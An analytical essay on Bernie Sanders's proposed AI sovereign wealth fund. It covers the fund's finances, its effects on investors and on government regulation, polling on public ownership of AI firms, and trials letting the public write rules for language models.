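Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could soon pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill lets Congress spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 per person. Congress would divide that money between direct payments and services such as health care and housing, so paying everyone $1,000 would leave almost nothing for the services.

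Most of the $7 trillion would have to come from companies other than the leading AI laboratories. Half of Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion is about 7 per cent of the total.

Finding the cash for payouts is a bigger problem. The bill says the fund can't be required to sell shares to make them, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, though he acknowledges that many AI companies make no profit. Because dividends go to every shareholder, companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. If they paid 1.2 per cent of their value, which is roughly what large American companies pay, the fund would get $84 billion, or about $250 per person.

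Sanders says the public can't lose money because it would pay nothing for the shares. The public would have no purchase price to lose, but people who came to rely on the payments could still lose that income.

### What a founder or investor would keep

Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion and has 100 million shares at $100 each. It gives the fund 100 million new shares. The company owns the same data centres and is still worth $10 billion, but each share is now worth $50. The original shareholders have lost half the value of their holdings and can't undo their investment, but new investors can buy shares at $50 and keep whatever those shares earn. If everyone believes the government will never do this again, new projects are as attractive as before. A tax on past investment therefore does much less damage than a tax of the same size on future investment.

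That belief would be hard to sustain, because a government that has raised trillions of dollars this way will be tempted to do it again. If investors see a one-in-five chance of another 50 per cent levy, they will expect to lose 10 per cent of anything they invest.

Two clauses in Sanders's tax make it permanent, although his office calls it one-time. Each new company would have to pay when its AI sales passed $200 million. Companies that had already paid would have to give the fund a matching share for every share they issued later, including those they gave to staff.

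The levy would affect start-ups well before they reached the threshold. Suppose an investor can buy a tenth of a start-up for $100 million, and the start-up will be worth $20 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Without the levy, the investor's stake would be worth $2 billion if the start-up succeeded, so a 5 per cent chance of success would be enough to break even, ignoring the years of waiting. The levy would cut the stake to a twentieth, worth $1 billion, so the chance would have to be 10 per cent. A founder who owned 30 per cent would get $3 billion from success instead of $6 billion. The founder would probably carry on, but the investor could easily put the money into another industry.

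The founder could also avoid the levy by selling the start-up for cash just before its sales reached the threshold. If the buyer were a large company that had already paid the levy, the founder would get the full price and owe the fund nothing. So the bill could encourage promising start-ups to sell to the largest companies, which is the opposite of what Sanders wants.

Selling new shares would become expensive for the large companies too. After the levy, private shareholders own half of the $10 billion company, or $5 billion. Suppose it sells $1 billion of new shares to build a data centre and gives the fund the same number free. Private shareholders still own half, but $1 billion of that half must now belong to the new investors. The old private shareholders break even only if the company becomes worth $12 billion, so the data centre has to add $2 billion of value. If it adds $1.5 billion,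 it is worth more than it cost, but the old private shareholders lose $250 million.

Borrowing wouldn't have this problem, because the fund would bear half the cost of the loan through its shares. The bill would therefore encourage AI companies to take on more debt, which would make them more likely to fail in a downturn. Anthropic raised its $107.3 billion in November by selling shares, and under the bill it would have had to give the fund an equal number for free.

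The fund could avoid most of this damage by paying for its half of any new shares. Norway does something similar with oil companies. It takes 78 per cent of their profits but also bears most of their investment costs through deductions and refunds. If the fund paid for its shares, the public would be risking its own money, and Sanders could no longer say that it had nothing to lose.

### Owner and regulator

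In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that a government can't be neutral towards a company it partly owns. He points out that the government also buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and can sue, prosecute or subsidise them. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) argues that even a small stake gives the government a financial reason to help the companies grow. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it often neglected the regulation.

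The larger a government's stake in AI companies, the more it would lose from a safety rule that lowered their value. If a rule cut their value by 10 per cent, a government with 5 per cent of a $1 trillion OpenAI would lose $5 billion, which is tiny compared with federal spending. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and its yearly payout would fall by about $100 per person. Voters would notice the smaller payout, and some would blame the rule.

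The ordinary taxes that some critics prefer would not completely avoid the conflict of interest. The United States taxes company profits at 21 per cent, so the government already gains when AI companies do well. Sanders's bill would also entitle it to half of their after-tax profits, which would raise its total share to about 60 per cent, roughly triple what it gets now.

A fund that owned half of every laboratory would also have less reason to care which one won. In the race model, this is like reducing the enmity between teams, which should make them more careful. The American Action Forum sees the same common ownership as a threat to competition. It may also be right, because laboratories with the same main owner might compete less on price as well as on speed.

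### Thierer's case against government stakes

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects any government ownership of AI companies. He calls full ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes "soft", and argues that both replace competition with political decisions. In his view, officials would have to choose which companies and methods to support, and companies would put more effort into pleasing officials than customers. He also argues that government would gain a way to control the output of AI models.

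Thierer's example of favouritism is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran it in the late 1970s, decided that the government should abolish it because it protected existing airlines so thoroughly, and the government did so. But the board regulated airlines and didn't own them, so the example counts equally against some of the regulation that might replace public ownership. Thierer would reply that he wants general rules that apply to everyone and leave officials less room for favours.

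Favouritism is a greater danger with a few separate deals than with Sanders's tax. If the government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would gain slightly from giving OpenAI a contract. If it owned half of both, as it would under the tax, it would have no financial reason to prefer either, though it might still protect them from start-ups that hadn't yet reached the tax's threshold.

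Thierer's best evidence is that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He fears that officials with similar power over an AI company would use it to change what its models say. That would be harder to detect than keeping a plant open, because few people would notice if a chatbot's answers became slightly more favorable to the president. Sanders's bill would make the commission publish its votes every quarter, but it exempts important information that a company hasn't made public, which could include a model's instructions.

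Supporters of public equity can reply that private owners already have this power. In February 2025, users found that xAI had instructed its chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. Sanders argues that his commissioners, unlike the companies' owners, would be accountable to the public. He also says AI companies already influence government by threatening to spend heavily against politicians who want to regulate them.

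The Grok case shows that private ownership doesn't prevent this kind of abuse. But Grok's users could switch to a company Musk didn't control, and they would have less protection if one fund had representatives at every large laboratory. Supporters therefore need an answer to Thierer's point about speech, even if they reject the rest of his case.

### Non-voting shares and an independent fund

A fund with non-voting shares would have no board seat from which to demand changes to a model. But officials could still threaten a company with investigations or lost contracts, as they can now. Independent managers could also make it harder for a president to reward friends with the fund's money, provided the courts did not let the president fire those managers.

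| Objection | Passive stake like Intel's | Sanders's fund | Independent fund with non-voting shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government profits from weak regulation | Yes, on a small scale | Yes, on a large scale | Yes, in proportion to its size |
| The government favours some companies | Yes, those it owns | Mostly large companies over start-ups | Less, if it owns the same share of each |
| Officials can influence models from the boardroom | No | Yes | No |
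| Investors put in less money | Not if the government pays | Yes | Only if it takes the shares free |

Neither change deals with the conflict between owner and regulator. Congress would still write the rules for AI companies and spend the money they earned for the fund. The fund could reduce this conflict by gradually exchanging its AI shares for shares in many industries. A rule that hurt AI companies would then cost the fund much less, and might help some of its other holdings. Diversifying would also protect the payments if AI companies did badly, but the public would gain less if AI became as profitable as Sanders expects.

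Sanders's main objection to non-voting shares would be that the public could no longer block a dangerous development. But his other bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would create a department that could refuse permission to every laboratory at once without owning shares in any of them. The fund probably couldn't stop them all at once with its votes.

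## Polls and trials: what the public wants and how well it decides

Most Americans tell pollsters they support Sanders's plan to move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and many respondents had probably never thought about the idea. A few experiments have involved people more deeply by letting them write the rules for an AI model.

### Support for owning AI companies

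For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight divided 1,690 American adults at random into two halves. Both halves read that a senator had proposed making AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". One half also read that the senator was Bernie Sanders. Support was 69 per cent without his name and 64 per cent with it.

The margin of error on that five-point gap is about five points, so Sanders's name may have made no difference overall, but it seems to have mattered to Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) puts their support at 59 per cent without the name and 48 per cent with it. Without the name, 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of independents were in favour. Most supporters were lukewarm, and only 21 per cent of respondents who didn't see the name strongly supported the plan.

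The parties swapped sides when Trump was the sponsor. In an August 2025 poll about his plan for government stakes in companies, 83 per cent of Republicans were in favour and 51 per cent of Democrats were against, according to The Washington Times (2025). Some of the difference may come from the plans themselves, since the government paid for its Intel shares, while Sanders's plan would have it take shares without paying.

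Pollsters have also got very different answers by asking about government ownership in general. Wilkins's *Los votantes desconfían de la propiedad del gobierno en empresas* reported a July 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by the broadcaster CNBC. Only 19 per cent thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies, 49 per cent thought it inappropriate and 32 per cent were undecided. Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) had found much the same.

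One likely reason for the gap between 69 and 19 per cent is that "a fund owned by the American public" sounds like something respondents would own, whereas "the federal government" suggests officials in Washington. CNBC also asked about companies of every kind and let people say they were undecided.

Few polls ask about complete public ownership of AI. The writer Chance Phillips commissioned a poll of Democratic voters that did, and reported the results in *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (Jacobin, 2026). He reports a supermajority for public ownership and operation of health care and the electricity grid, and a slight majority for the railways. He says only that far more respondents supported public ownership of AI than opposed it, which suggests that many were undecided. The poll also covered only Democrats, who are the easiest voters to persuade on this subject.

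### One-sided questions about unfamiliar policies

Verasight did not let people answer "don't know" about the stock transfer, but many chose that kind of answer on questions that offered it. Fifty-six per cent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to say whether the government or Anthropic was the better judge of a new Anthropic model's safety, and 35 per cent weren't sure who should have the final say in such disputes generally.

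If 35 per cent also had no real opinion about the stock transfer, and split in the same proportions as everyone else when they had to choose, a poll with a "not sure" option would have found about 45 per cent in support and 20 per cent opposed. The plan would still have been well ahead, but without a majority.

People will even give opinions on policies that don't exist. In the late 1970s researchers in Cincinnati invented a Public Affairs Act and asked residents about it, and about a third took a position. People who do this may be guessing what the policy is from its name or from who supports it, rather than lying.

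Verasight's question also left out the drawbacks. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists objections about property rights and lower investment. A more balanced question would mention that existing shareholders, including pension savers, would lose half the value of their shares. It would also include the argument for public ownership that AI companies built their models from the public's writing and research. It is unclear whether support would fall after people had read both.

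A poll for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician who campaigns for AI safety, has a similar problem. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters of both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. Few people would choose the billionaires, and the answer doesn't show whether voters would prefer decisions to be made by Congress, an agency or a citizens' assembly. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues, so a politician who ignored their wishes on AI might not lose many votes.

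Support also looks smaller when people see several policies together. In July, Verasight showed 1,000 adults seven policies and let them choose as many as they liked. The most popular, chosen by 39.9 per cent, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend (Verasight, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). The tax would give people money from AI without giving the state any shares.

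The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to avoid these problems. It usually gives people a short briefing, with arguments for and against a proposal, before asking their opinion. Its July 2026 surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 congressional districts found large majorities in both parties for proposals to regulate AI, according to Opinion Today (2026). These surveys are better evidence than an ordinary poll that people would still want regulation after a debate, but they don't show whether people would still want the government to own half of OpenAI.

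### Trust in the government

Most Americans want the government to have power over AI companies. In Verasight's June survey, 81 per cent would let the government block the release of a risky system, and support was similar among Democrats (83 per cent) and Republicans (80 per cent). In safety disputes, 49 per cent would give the government the final say and 15 per cent would give it to the companies. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 68 per cent said the government does too little to regulate AI.

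They have much less faith in the people who would use that power. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

A February poll seems to contradict the support for giving the government the final say. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67 per cent thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagreed. But the government was then demanding fewer limits on military use of AI, whereas in June it was questioning whether a model was safe. Perhaps people side with whoever is being more careful. If so, they might prefer Bostrom's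 arrangement, in which the company and the government can each say no, to state ownership.

Many voters might count it as an advantage if public laboratories were slower, as Khanna warns they would be. In the October poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. On the other hand, 57 per cent in Verasight's June survey were excited about what AI could do for health care, though Verasight did not ask how long they would be willing to wait for it.

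All these polls are American, so we can learn little from them about the other people an international consortium would serve. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024, and 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. But people can want regulation without wanting the state to build or own AI.

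### A model trained on the public's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public decision-making about technology, let a sample of Americans write rules for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. It builds on constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and learns to produce the answers it judges better.

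The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had struggled in a pilot.
2. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They started with 21 examples and had to cast 30 votes before adding anything. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
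3. The researchers cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training couldn't satisfy, such as telling the AI to report crimes.
4. They kept the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.
5. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

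To measure how broad support was, the researchers used voting patterns to sort participants into two groups with different opinions. They then multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other. If 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other agreed, the statement would score 0.57. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72, so this one would be left out, even though over 80 per cent of all participants agreed with it. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent of each to agree.

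This process requires much more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that it is a kind of majority rule. It protects a minority large enough to form one of the two groups, but a smaller minority, such as people with a rare disability, has to rely on the others being considerate.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity. It also included a principle that the AI should be understanding and flexible towards people with disabilities, which Anthropic's did not specifically include.

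### How the two models compared

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as people rated it | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, as people rated it | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The two models were equally capable. The ratings in the last two rows work like chess ratings. Anthropic's model leads the public's by 22 points, which means that people would prefer its answers about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues call this small difference only just statistically significant.

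The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was especially large for disability. To measure bias, the researchers used questions that don't contain enough information to answer and checked whether the model fell back on a stereotype.

The model trained on the public's principles was slightly worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to take sides. But it was more likely to answer questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while Anthropic's model refused to answer.

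This is good evidence that ordinary people can write sensible rules for a chatbot without making it less capable, though it was not a hard test of that claim. A model gets most of its knowledge from its earlier training, which was the same for both models, so a list of principles about fairness and clarity was unlikely to make one worse at mathematics. The experiment also provides no evidence about whether a public body could have done the earlier training.

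Huang and colleagues didn't directly measure whether each model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how well such models follow particular principles. A vote on a rule achieves little if the model doesn't follow it. Huang and colleagues also left it to the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

### What developers did with public input

In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited this experiment, but it didn't replace its constitution with the public's.

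Meta held a larger exercise in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read arguments for and against proposals about chatbots, discussed them in small groups and questioned experts. Afterwards, most were willing to let chatbots behave like humans, as long as users knew they were talking to AI. Meta did not have to follow their advice.

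In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models. Their views mostly matched its existing rules. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some rules and kept others, including its limits on political messages tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI may have been right to keep those limits, but the participants were only consulted, because the company decided which of their views to act on.

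*Chain of Alignment* (2024) asked the public to set goals for how a model should answer questions about mental health, and mental-health experts to write the rules for achieving them. This seems sensible, since people know what kind of help they want but may not know which replies would be dangerous to someone in distress. A public laboratory could divide the work the same way, although vague goals would give its experts a lot of power.

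### Spending, speed, secrecy and release

None of these exercises asked people to make the decisions that matter most at a frontier laboratory. A polite, unbiased chatbot suits nearly everyone, but spending $10 billion on chips takes money from something else, and sick people could die if a laboratory waits a year for more safety tests. Participants making these decisions would have opposing interests, and companies would have good reason to lobby them.

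The method Huang and colleagues used to find agreement would work badly in such cases. Suppose 60 per cent of each group wants to release a model now and 40 per cent wants to wait. Releasing it scores 0.36 and waiting scores 0.16, so neither comes close to passing. The default for cases without agreement then applies, so whoever chose that default has in effect made the decision.

Citizens can deal with hard questions if they have time. Ireland's citizens' assembly, 99 people chosen to be representative of the public, spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended a much more liberal law. Voters then approved the constitutional change in a referendum. But the assembly's evidence could all be public, and the country could wait for its answer. A panel deciding whether to release a frontier model might have only a few days, and might need to see test results that would help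 someone build a weapon.

### Support, competence and the right to decide

Polls can show that a public laboratory would be popular, but not whether officials could run it well, which Khanna doubts. The trials don't show this either, because the people who wrote the principles didn't have to hire staff or build a data centre. The trials do, however, weaken the objection that the public is too ignorant to give useful instructions.

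Being good at making a decision doesn't give anyone the right to make it. Anthropic's researchers may be the best judges of whether their model is dangerous, but that doesn't entitle them to impose the danger on everyone else. People who aren't very interested in AI still have a claim to a say, just as people who never vote still have the right to vote. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life*, 78.4 per cent of people felt they had little or no say in how companies and the government develop and regulate AI. Himmelreich would give them that say by improving agencies rather than by holding more meetings.

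A developer could test the public's competence on harder questions without giving up any control. It could pay randomly chosen panels to study several of its past release decisions, using the test results available at the time and hearing experts argue for and against release. Before learning what happened next, each panel would decide whether to release the model. The developer could then check whether the panels' choices or its own had better anticipated the problems that users later found. Because the models would already be public, most of the test results would no longer need to be secret.
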